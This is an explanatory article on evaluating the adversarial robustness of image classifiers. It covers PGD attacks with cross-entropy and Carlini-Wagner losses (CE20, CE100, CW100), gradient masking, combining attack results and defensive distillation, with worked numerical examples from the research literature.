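# Cross-Entropy and Carlini-Wagner Multi-Step Attacks (CE20, CE100, CW100) in the Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness

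## What a robust-accuracy figure measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers after someone has altered its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, often tested on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs. Researchers who propose a more robust classifier normally attack it themselves and report the percentage of test images it still classifies correctly. Many papers report several of these percentages for one model, one for each attack, in columns with headings such as CE20, CE100 and CW100. The letters identify the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's answer is) that the attack maximises, and the digits give the number of steps it takes.

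Robust-accuracy figures have often proved unreliable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, says that most papers proposing a defence are soon shown to be wrong, and attributes much of this to the difficulty of testing robustness. That difficulty starts with defining what is being tested.

### Logits, softmax and adversarial examples

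An image classifier takes in pixels and returns a class. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers, and there are ten classes, among them ship, frog and truck. From the 3,072 numbers the classifier computes ten raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$, and it answers with the class whose logit is highest. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

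$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change these probabilities. Multiplying the logits by ten keeps the predicted class the same but raises the first probability to within a few billionths of 1. A classifier can therefore become far more confident without changing any of its predictions, which matters for any attack that relies on the probabilities.

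An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that an imperceptible perturbation, if chosen rather than random, could change a network's prediction arbitrarily. They had expected networks to tolerate such perturbations, since a change too small to see cannot turn one object into another. A theoretical paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), illustrates the effect with two pictures of a panda that look identical to the human eye. The network names the animal correctly in the original but incorrectly in the altered copy.

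An attack can greatly reduce an ordinary network's accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits in the usual way and measured 99.2% accuracy on the test images. A simple single-step attack reduced accuracy to 6.4%.

### The usual test

A claim of robustness means little without a statement of what the attacker may do. Security researchers call this statement a threat model, and Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most CIFAR-10 papers have adopted the same threat model and run the attack on all 10,000 test images.

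The attack is untargeted, which means it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. If the image shows a frog, "ship" and "bird" both count as success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, which is harder in principle, so accuracy under targeted attacks tends to be higher and does not belong in the same column as accuracy under untargeted ones.

A budget, written ε, limits what the attacker can do. It usually limits the ℓ∞ distance between the original image and the altered one, which is the largest change to any single colour value. At ε = 8/255, the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 255. Papers write this budget as 8/255, as 0.031 (rounded) or as "8 pixels", where "pixels" means units of intensity, not the number of pixels changed. The budget has to be small enough that the image's true class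 stays the same. At ε = 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier could do better than guessing.

The attack is "white-box", meaning that it may use the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design.

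The test is narrow and does not cover rotations, blur or a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues call threat models of this kind highly limited but recommend them because they are precise enough to make a claim falsifiable. They also think a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Passing the test does not imply that a model will be robust under those conditions.

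### Why each figure is an upper bound

What one would like to know is the share of test images that the classifier $C$ gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget. For test images $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$, this is

$$R(C) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{x':\, \|x'-x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x') = y_i\big],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. An image scores 1 only if the classifier is right at every point inside the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, reserve the term "robust accuracy" for this ideal quantity. In most tables the term means something easier to compute, accuracy after one particular attack. An attack $A$ takes an image and returns one altered image, and Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial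 Robustness*, write the resulting accuracy as

$$\mathrm{Acc}(C, A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(A(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

If an attack stays inside the budget, the altered image $A(x_i)$ is one of the points over which the minimum in $R(C)$ is taken. Each term in the sum for $\mathrm{Acc}(C,A)$ is then at least as large as the matching term in the sum for $R(C)$, so $\mathrm{Acc}(C,A) \ge R(C)$. A wrong answer shows that the image has an adversarial example, but an attack that finds none may have missed one that a better attack would find.

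Checking every point is infeasible. Even if colour values move only in whole units, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 settings (from −8 to +8), which makes about $10^{3780}$ candidates for a single image. A general shortcut is also unlikely, since the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but they often underestimate robustness by a wide margin, especially when the training did not aim at certification. Papers therefore mostly report upper bounds, and how far these lie above the true value is unknown.

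A low figure is therefore much more conclusive than a high one. If accuracy after an attack is 10%, then for 90% of the test images there is an input within the budget on which the model fails, and anyone with the model can verify this. An accuracy of 60% doesn't prove that the model would withstand every other attack within the budget on the surviving images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same imbalance, noting that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

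### A robust model or a weak attack

A high robust-accuracy figure can mean that the model has few adversarial examples within the budget, or that it has many and the attack fails to find them. The figure alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) sets out both explanations and defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack achieves.

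Adversarial training is the best-established way to get a model that really is robust. The idea is to train the classifier on attacked images instead of clean ones. Mądry and colleagues express it as a minimax problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, $S$ for the set of perturbations within the budget, and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximisation is an attack that searches, for each image $x$, for the perturbation δ that makes the current model most wrong. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights so that the model does better even on those perturbed images. In practice the two alternate. The procedure runs a short attack on each batch of training images, then updates the weights on the result. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network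 of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on them after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss were small for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed on those images. But the inner attack only approximates the maximum, so training can lower the loss at the points that attack reaches either by making the model robust or by making it hard for that one attack to handle. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against testing a model only with the attack used in its training.

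Gradient masking is the usual reason a model is hard to attack without being robust. Most white-box attacks, including all those behind the CE and CW columns, use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise the loss. A model masks its gradients when this information is useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. The gradient may be zero or missing because the defence includes an operation with no derivative, such as rounding the pixel values, or noisy because the defence adds randomness each time it classifies. It may also vanish or explode over a very long computation, or point the wrong way because training has distorted the loss surface around each image. An attacker can often still find the adversarial examples by using a different loss, substituting an approximate gradient, or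 ignoring gradients and querying the model.

Gradient masking was common in published defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also examined adversarial training as practised by Mądry and colleagues, one of the nine, and found no sign of masking and nothing to contradict the original claims.

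The same paper lists five symptoms to look for:

- a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps;
- an attack without access to the gradients beats one with access;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget does not bring more successes.

Each of these symptoms would be impossible, or at least very odd, if the gradient attack were working properly. Their absence is weaker evidence that it is working. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the symptoms may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) later objected, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, which it is not.

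A single column of robust-accuracy figures can badly mislead a reader about which defence is stronger. Uesato and colleagues compared two defences on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8: PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up an image before it reaches the classifier, and adversarial training. Under evaluations of the kind used in the original papers, PixelDefend scored 75% and the adversarially trained model 47%. Uesato and colleagues then used an attack that estimates the direction of change by querying the model at nearby points, without using its gradients. PixelDefend fell below 10%. For the adversarially trained model, they report only that the figure is below 47%, with no collapse. The order of the two defences had reversed, and a reader could not have predicted this from the original two scores.

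### Reading a row

Papers that print several columns give more information than that. The row below comes from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018), which proposed a faster form of adversarial training. The asterisk means that Wang and Zhang retrained the model of Mądry and colleagues themselves. They used it as a baseline and tested it on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget and an untargeted white-box attacker.

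| Accuracy (%) | clean | CE20 | CW20 | CE100 | CW100 | CW200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry* | 88.0 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 48.1 | 48.1 |

"Clean" is accuracy with no attack. "CE20" is accuracy after 20 gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the true class. "CW100" is accuracy after 100 steps on a loss from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which compares logits directly. The figures measure the defended model's accuracy, so a stronger attack gives a lower number. On this model, 100 steps reduce accuracy slightly more than 20, and cross-entropy reduces it slightly more than CW.

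Robust accuracy counts images that the model misclassifies without any attack as errors. The 12 points missing from the clean column are therefore missing from every other column, and CE20 lowers this model's accuracy by another 40.4 points. Some papers instead report an attack success rate, which covers only the images the model classified correctly before the attack, so subtracting it from 100 does not give robust accuracy. For CE20, the success rate would be 40.4 out of 88.0, or 45.9%.

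Accuracy under each attack is an upper bound on the same unknown quantity, so the lowest figure, 47.2% under CE100, is the tightest bound. Averaging the figures would be meaningless. Combining the attacks might give a tighter bound, because they may succeed on different images. If a single model had exactly these figures, it would classify 8,800 clean images correctly, and of those it would still classify 4,720 correctly under CE100 and 4,810 under CW100. These figures alone would allow the number classified correctly under both attacks to be anywhere from 730 to 4,720. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to combine attacks image by image, counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it, though they note that in practice the result is often very close to that of the single best attack. The printed row does not include this combined figure.

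In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. They used it to check the published figures of about fifty models, including many defences of the period.

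## How CE20, CE100 and CW100 are constructed

CE20, CE100 and CW100 are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) with different losses and step counts. Gradient descent usually minimises a loss, but these attacks take steps to increase it.

### The algorithm

PGD starts from an image $x$ with true class $y$, a model, a loss $L$, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps $T$. With colour values on the scale from 0 to 255, it runs as follows:

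1. Random start: add an independent random number between −ε and ε to each of the 3,072 colour values.
2. Gradient: run the current image through the model, compute the loss, and work out how fast the loss would rise with each colour value. This gives 3,072 numbers.
3. Sign: replace each of these numbers by +1, −1 or 0, according to its sign.
4. Step: change each colour value by α times its sign.
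5. Projection: move any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and any value below 0 or above 255 back to 0 or 255.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until $T$ steps are complete, then classify the result. A wrong answer means that the attack has broken the image.

In symbols, one pass through lines 2 to 5 is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

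where $S$ is the set of valid images within the budget around $x$, and $\Pi_S$ is the projection into it. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Training uses the same kind of gradient calculation to change the weights while the images stay fixed.

For their CIFAR-10 tests, Wang and Zhang used the usual budget of 8, a step of 2 and a random start. A colour value of 100 in the original image may therefore range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive twice in a row, the value goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 106. A value of 252 in the original may only range from 244 to 255, because the scale ends at 255.

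Discarding the size of the gradient suits the ℓ∞ budget. For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly $\sum_j g_j \delta_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient for colour value $j$. If no $\delta_j$ may exceed α in size, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full α in the direction of its own gradient. A value with a gradient of 0.001 therefore moves as far as one with a gradient of 50, and only a value with a gradient of exactly zero stays where it is.

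The random start makes a single run slightly weaker, at least when the run is short. Wang and Zhang attacked one of their own networks with and without it. Under a one-step attack with a step of 8, accuracy was 62.6% from the original image and 70.2% from a random start. Under seven steps of 2, it was 46.8% and 48.4%. This is partly because one step of 8 from the original image takes every value to the edge of the budget, while the same step upwards from a starting offset of −5 ends at +3. Wang and Zhang report that the effect becomes very small as the number of steps grows. The advantage of a random start is that a second run from a different point may succeed where the first one failed.

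### What more steps buy

Each colour value can change by up to 8 levels in either direction, a range of 16 levels. Twenty steps of 2 can cover 40 levels, enough to cross that range two and a half times, and a hundred steps can cover 200. Seven steps can cover only 14, so a value that starts at one end of the range can't reach the other.

Distance therefore stops being the constraint well before step 20. The later steps matter because the gradient is only a local guide. It describes the loss surface around the current image, and after each step the attack recomputes it at the new one. Wang and Zhang measured the effect of extra steps on their retrained copy of Mądry's network, using cross-entropy throughout:

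| Steps × step size | 1 × 8 | 2 × 8 | 7 × 2 | 20 × 2 | 100 × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels covered | 8 | 16 | 14 | 40 | 200 |
| Accuracy (%) | 57.0 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 47.2 |

Going from 7 steps to 20 lowers accuracy by 3.6 points, and the next 80 steps lower it by only another 0.4. This plateau may mean that the attack has found nearly all the adversarial examples within the budget, but a fixed step size can also produce one. Once a colour value has reached the edge of the budget, steps of 2 can only move it among nine offsets from its original value (−8, −6 and so on up to 8), unless it reaches the end of the colour scale. If the loss peaks between two of these offsets, the value will jump back and forth across the peak.

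Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) for 1,000 steps at several fixed step sizes. The loss levelled off below what they reached with a step size that shrinks automatically when progress stalls. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. If CE20 and CE100 give similar results, 80 more steps of the same kind achieve little, but a better attack may still exist.

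### Cost

Each step requires one forward pass, which computes the logits and the loss from the image, and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to the colour values. CE20 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images therefore uses 200,000 forward and 200,000 backward passes, plus 10,000 forward passes to classify the final images. CE100 and CW100 each use 1,000,000 forward and 1,000,000 backward passes, plus 10,000 forward passes for the final classification. Measuring clean accuracy requires 10,000 forward passes and no backward passes.

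Nearly all the computation goes into the attack steps. The choice of loss makes almost no difference, because both losses are trivial to compute from the logits. Wang and Zhang's row for one model covers CE20, CW20, CE100, CW100 and CW200, which total 440 steps per image, or 4.4 million forward and backward passes over 10,000 images. They averaged each figure over three separately trained networks, which triples the total.

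An evaluator can save some of this computation by skipping images the model already misclassifies and stopping on each image once the attack succeeds. Even without these savings, 20 steps take little enough computation that *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses PGD-20 as its unit of computation. It reports that AutoAttack takes about 65 times as much computation as PGD-20 on one adversarially trained network.

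### The two losses

The gradient in line 2 has a part that depends on the model and a part that depends on the loss. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

Each vector $\nabla_x z_i$ describes how the image affects one logit and does not depend on the loss. The loss determines only the coefficients $\partial L/\partial z_i$, one per class, so on CIFAR-10 a CE step and a CW step from the same image differ only because of these ten coefficients.

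In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss and its coefficients are:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad \text{for } i \neq y$$

The true class has a negative coefficient, so a step tends to lower its logit. Each wrong class has a positive coefficient equal to the probability the model currently gives it.

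The CW loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit:

$$\mathrm{CW} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The CW loss gives the true class's logit a coefficient of −1, the highest wrong-class logit a coefficient of +1, and all other logits a coefficient of 0. The loss is negative when the model classifies the input correctly and positive when it doesn't.

CW100 is PGD with this loss. The original CW attack is a different algorithm, which looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

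### A worked example

If a three-class model outputs logits $z = (4, 2, 1)$ and class 1 is the true class, softmax gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log 0.844 = 0.170$, and its gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042). The CW loss is $2 - 4 = -2$, and its gradient is (−1, 1, 0).

Now multiply the logits by 10 and by 100. The predictions stay the same, so exactly the same images are adversarial.

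| Logits | CE coefficients, exact | CE coefficients in single precision | CW loss | CW coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1) | (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042) | (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042) | −2 | (−1, 1, 0) |
| (40, 20, 10) | (−2.1×10⁻⁹, 2.1×10⁻⁹, 9.4×10⁻¹⁴) | (0, 2.1×10⁻⁹, 9.4×10⁻¹⁴) | −20 | (−1, 1, 0) |
| (400, 200, 100) | (−1.4×10⁻⁸⁷, 1.4×10⁻⁸⁷, 5.1×10⁻¹³¹) | (0, 0, 0) | −200 | (−1, 1, 0) |

Small coefficients alone would do no harm, because PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient. With exact arithmetic, the cross-entropy attack would work well even in the bottom row. But neural networks usually run in 32-bit single precision, which causes rounding errors that matter in two places. The first is just below 1, where the stored numbers are about 6×10⁻⁸ apart. At ten times the original logits, the true class has a probability of 1 − 2.1×10⁻⁹, which rounds to exactly 1, so its coefficient $p_y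 - 1$ becomes zero. The attack then still raises the wrong classes' logits but no longer lowers the true class's logit.

The other failure is underflow. The smallest positive number that single precision can store is about 1.4×10⁻⁴⁵, so when the logits are multiplied by a hundred, all the coefficients become zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero for every colour value. PGD returns its random starting point whether it takes 20 steps or 100, so accuracy on such images is accuracy under random noise.

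The true class's coefficient becomes zero in the computation when its logit exceeds the runner-up's by about 17, and the remaining coefficients become zero when the gap reaches roughly 100. In practice the gradient can vanish sooner, because the backward pass multiplies these tiny coefficients by other small numbers before it reaches the pixels.

In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took a network trained with a form of adversarial training and multiplied its logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. This scaling doesn't change the predicted class for any given input, but accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy changed markedly. An attacker can therefore divide large logits by a constant before computing the loss, which can restore the gradient without changing the model's predictions.

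The CW coefficients do not depend on the scale of the logits. The logits' gradients $\nabla_x z_i$ grow with the logits, but taking the sign removes that factor. Croce and Hein caution that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient of the CW loss too, since the loss still changes with scale. For example, a designer could shrink the logits until their gradients underflowed.

The protection also depends on computing the CW loss from logits. Xu and colleagues write the same formula with softmax probabilities instead, which gives coefficients of (−0.228, 0.198, 0.031) in the example above. These coefficients shrink as the probabilities of the wrong classes shrink, and when the original logits are multiplied by a hundred, they underflow just as the cross-entropy coefficients do. An attack built from that formula could be called CW100 but would have the same weakness as CE100.

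### All the wrong classes, or only the runner-up

In the example, cross-entropy divides its upward push between the wrong classes, with 73% on class 2 and 27% on class 3. The split depends on the scale of the logits. If the logits are divided by ten, it is 52% to 48%. If they are multiplied by ten, class 2 gets more than 99.99%, and without rounding, cross-entropy would be almost identical to CW.

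Spreading the push can be wasteful, since an untargeted attack needs only one wrong class to overtake the true one. A higher cross-entropy loss also doesn't guarantee progress. For example, a model might give one altered image the probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and another (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), where class 1 is again the true class. It classifies the first image correctly and the second incorrectly, yet the first has the higher cross-entropy loss, 0.92 against 0.80, because that loss depends only on the probability of the true class. The CW loss ranks them correctly, at −0.29 for the first and +0.11 for the second. Gao and colleagues give this as the reason for judging an altered image by its margin rather than by the probability of the true class.

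The CW loss has its own difficulty because the runner-up can change between steps. Suppose class 1 is the true class and the logits are (4, 2, 1.9). The first step uses the coefficients (−1, 1, 0), but the same pixel changes may also raise the logit of class 3, giving (3.5, 2.3, 2.4). The next step then uses (−1, 0, 1). If the changes that raise the logit of class 3 lower that of class 2, the attack partly undoes its previous step, and it may alternate between the two classes without getting either past the true one. It may also stay with a runner-up that can't overtake the true class while another class could.

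Gao and colleagues avoid the switching by fixing a wrong class $t$ for the whole run and maximising $z_t - z_y$. They run the attack once for each wrong class and keep the most successful result. In their comparison at 20 steps on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 48.3% with cross-entropy, 49.1% with CW and 51.4% with fixed classes. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the rates were 41.9%, 45.1% and 47.6%. Some of this gain may come from running the attack several times per image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching.

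Neither loss is always stronger. Croce and Hein ran PGD with both on dozens of published models, using 100 steps and five restarts. With a step size of a quarter of the budget, the same ratio as Wang and Zhang's 2 out of 8, cross-entropy was slightly stronger against a model by Alayrac and colleagues, which kept 60.7% accuracy under cross-entropy and 61.9% under CW. CW was stronger against a model by Rice and colleagues, which kept 56.8% under cross-entropy and 55.2% under CW. Differences of a point or so in either direction are common on adversarially trained models and provide little evidence about gradient masking, whereas a gap of tens of points would provide more.

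### Where the labels come from

Wang and Zhang (2018) use the labels CE7, CE20 and CW200. They explain that CE stands for cross-entropy and that CW200 "means using CW loss and 200 steps PGD".

An earlier table in their paper uses a second notation, with columns headed PGD20-2 and PGD100-2, where the last digit is the step size. For the retrained Mądry network, those columns report 47.6% and 47.2%, the same figures as under CE20 and CE100 later in the paper. Unlike the PGD labels, the CE labels include the loss and omit the step size.

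A year later, the same two researchers changed the notation again. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) wrote PGD$T$ and CW$T$ for attacks with $T$ steps. Their PGD100 is the older CE100, and they reprinted a CE100 result of 55.2% from the 2018 paper under the new name.

This newer notation is easy to misread. A table with columns for PGD100 and CW100 seems to compare two algorithms, but both columns come from PGD. A reader who sees only the table could mistake CW100 for the original CW attack with 100 iterations. Zhang and Wang explain in their text that their CW attack is the CW loss "within the PGD framework". Wang and Zhang distinguished the two attacks in the appendix to the 2018 paper, where they call the original "Ori-CW".

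### Settings missing from the labels

The label CE100 can refer to different attacks in different papers, and even within one paper. In Wang and Zhang's paper, CE100 on CIFAR-10 has a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, while the 100-step attacks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, have a budget of 16 and a step size of 1. Wang and Zhang did add a suffix to the ImageNet labels to distinguish untargeted attacks from attacks aimed at a random class.

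Step size can matter more than the step count, and the name CE100 does not specify it. Croce and Hein repeated their 100-step attacks with steps of a tenth, a quarter and twice the budget, or 0.8, 2 and 16 for a budget of 8. The choice hardly mattered for Mądry's network, whose accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was 44.9%, 44.8% and 46.5%. But the accuracy of a defence that Mustafa and colleagues published in 2019 fell from 17.0% to 13.8% and then 4.4% as the step size grew.

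A step of 16 would normally be a poor choice because it is as wide as the whole permitted range. At each step, every colour value with a nonzero gradient jumps to one edge of the budget, so the attack can't settle in between. Croce and Hein compare the attack to an informed random search. They attribute its success to defences that distort the loss surface so badly that careful gradient ascent fails.

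Papers don't always state the step size. For example, Zhang and Wang give the budget and step counts of their test attacks in the main text, but not the step size.

The label also omits the number of restarts. An evaluator who repeats an attack from several random points counts an image as broken if any run succeeds, so restarts can only lower the measured accuracy, and the computation grows in proportion to their number. Wang and Zhang mention a random start but no restarts. Croce and Hein cite an evaluation by Qin and colleagues that used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. This is up to 36,000 steps per image, 1,800 times as many as in a single run of CE20.

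For CW columns, there may also be a confidence cap. The original CW attack has a confidence setting κ, and an implementation of CW100 could include it by replacing the loss with

$$\min\Big(\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y,\; \kappa\Big).$$

Once the runner-up leads the true class by more than κ, the gradient is zero and the image stops changing. With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as the model is wrong. This counts as a success, but it leaves the image so close to the decision boundary that a small disturbance, such as rounding the colour values to whole numbers, could reverse the result. Without a cap, the attack keeps changing the image and may end at an error that is harder to reverse. Wang and Zhang list a confidence of 0 for their runs of the original CW attack and give no value for CW20, CW100 or CW200.

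Finally, an implementation has to specify which image to return. The basic algorithm returns the last one. Since a fixed step can overshoot, an image may be misclassified after step 60 but correctly classified again after step 100, in which case the attack counts as a failure. For the same reason, CE100 may fail on an image where CE20 succeeds, even from the same starting point.

Croce and Hein's version of PGD keeps the image with the highest loss so far, which prevents most such mistakes but not all when the loss is cross-entropy. Of the two altered images compared earlier, it would keep the one with probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), which the model classifies correctly, and discard the one the model misclassifies. Checking the predicted class at every step avoids the problem and takes almost no extra computation, because each forward pass already produces the logits.

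### Combining the columns

The printed percentages don't reveal how many images survive every attack, because they don't show which images each attack broke. Suppose that a test has ten images, that CE100 breaks images 1 to 5, and that CW100 breaks images 3 to 7:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE100 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% |
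| CW100 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% |
| Both | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 30% |

Both columns would read 50%, but only images 8, 9 and 10 survive both attacks, so the combined accuracy would be 30%. If CW100 had instead broken the same images as the other attack, 1 to 5, the columns would look the same and the combined accuracy would be 50%. A reader who saw only the columns might mistake their agreement for evidence that the true figure is about 50%.

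For attacks $A_1, \dots, A_m$, the combined figure is the per-image worst case:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{k} \mathbf{1}\big[C(A_k(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

The minimum over attacks is taken for each example before summing, so an example counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Taking the lowest accuracy among the printed columns instead can give a higher figure but never a lower one. Restarts follow the same rule, with each run counting as a separate attack.

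How much the combination adds depends on the model. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on Mądry's network. The most successful one left 44.28% accuracy, and taking the worst case for each image lowered this only to 44.04%, so the other three attacks broke few images that it had missed. On a defence by Xiao and colleagues, taking the worst case lowered accuracy from 20.4% to 18.5%.

If only the combined figure matters, running the attacks in sequence takes less computation. A model with 47.2% accuracy under CE100 still classifies 4,720 of 10,000 images correctly, and running CW100 on only those images takes 472,000 forward and backward passes instead of a million. However, this doesn't give a separate accuracy for CW100, because the attack isn't run on the other images. When a paper reports separate columns, both attacks have already been run in full, and the combined figure only requires comparing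 the two lists of results. This comparison has to be made separately for each network. Wang and Zhang's percentages are averages over three networks, so even a reader who knew how far the two attacks overlapped on one network could not recover the combined figure from them.

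## Defensive distillation and the origin of the Carlini-Wagner loss

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced the loss used in CW100 while trying to break a defence called defensive distillation. This defence produces networks with very large logits, so attacks that differentiate through the softmax get almost no gradient.

### Training at one temperature and testing at another

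Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues devised distillation to transfer what a large network has learned to a smaller one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence that uses two networks of the same size. Their method relies on a version of softmax that divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature:

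$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Ordinary softmax has $T = 1$, and a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Logits of 4, 2 and 0, which ordinary softmax turns into 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, give 0.340, 0.333 and 0.327 at $T = 100$. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the images and their true classes, with softmax at a high temperature.
2. Run the training images through this network at the same temperature and record the probabilities.
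3. Train a second network at that temperature, with the recorded probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than the true class alone. If a badly written 7 looks like a 1, the first network might give 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1", and the second network learns that the two digits resemble each other. Papernot and colleagues expected this to stop the second network from fitting the training images too tightly, so that its output would vary more smoothly. They supported the idea with a derivative. At temperature $T$, the gradient of class $i$'s probability with respect to the image is

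$$\nabla_x p_i = \frac{p_i}{T} \sum_l p_l \,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_l).$$

For fixed logits, a higher temperature $T$ shrinks the gradient of the softmax output with respect to the input. Papernot et al. expected this benefit to remain when $T$ is set back to 1, because the weights stay the same, but said this needed further analysis.

But the logits change during training. A network needs logits about 100 times larger than usual to give one class a clear lead at $T = 100$, and it learns to produce them. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the ten logits for each image and found that this sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

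Setting the temperature back to 1 removes the division and leaves the large logits. Softmax then gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others almost 0. In the formula above, the term for $l = i$ is zero, and every other term multiplies the probabilities of two different classes, at least one of which is close to zero. The gradient is therefore nearly zero however strongly the pixels affect the logits, and in single precision it often underflows to exactly zero.

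### The drop from 95% to 0.5%

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack of their own, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. It changes a few pixels by a large amount instead of all of them by a little. At each step it uses gradients to pick the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class and sets them to an extreme value. It gives up after changing 112 input values. They took 100 test images from each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, and tried to turn each image into all nine wrong classes, which made 900 targets per network. The share of targets that the attack reached fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

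| Training temperature | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| 1 | 91 | 92.78 |
| 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

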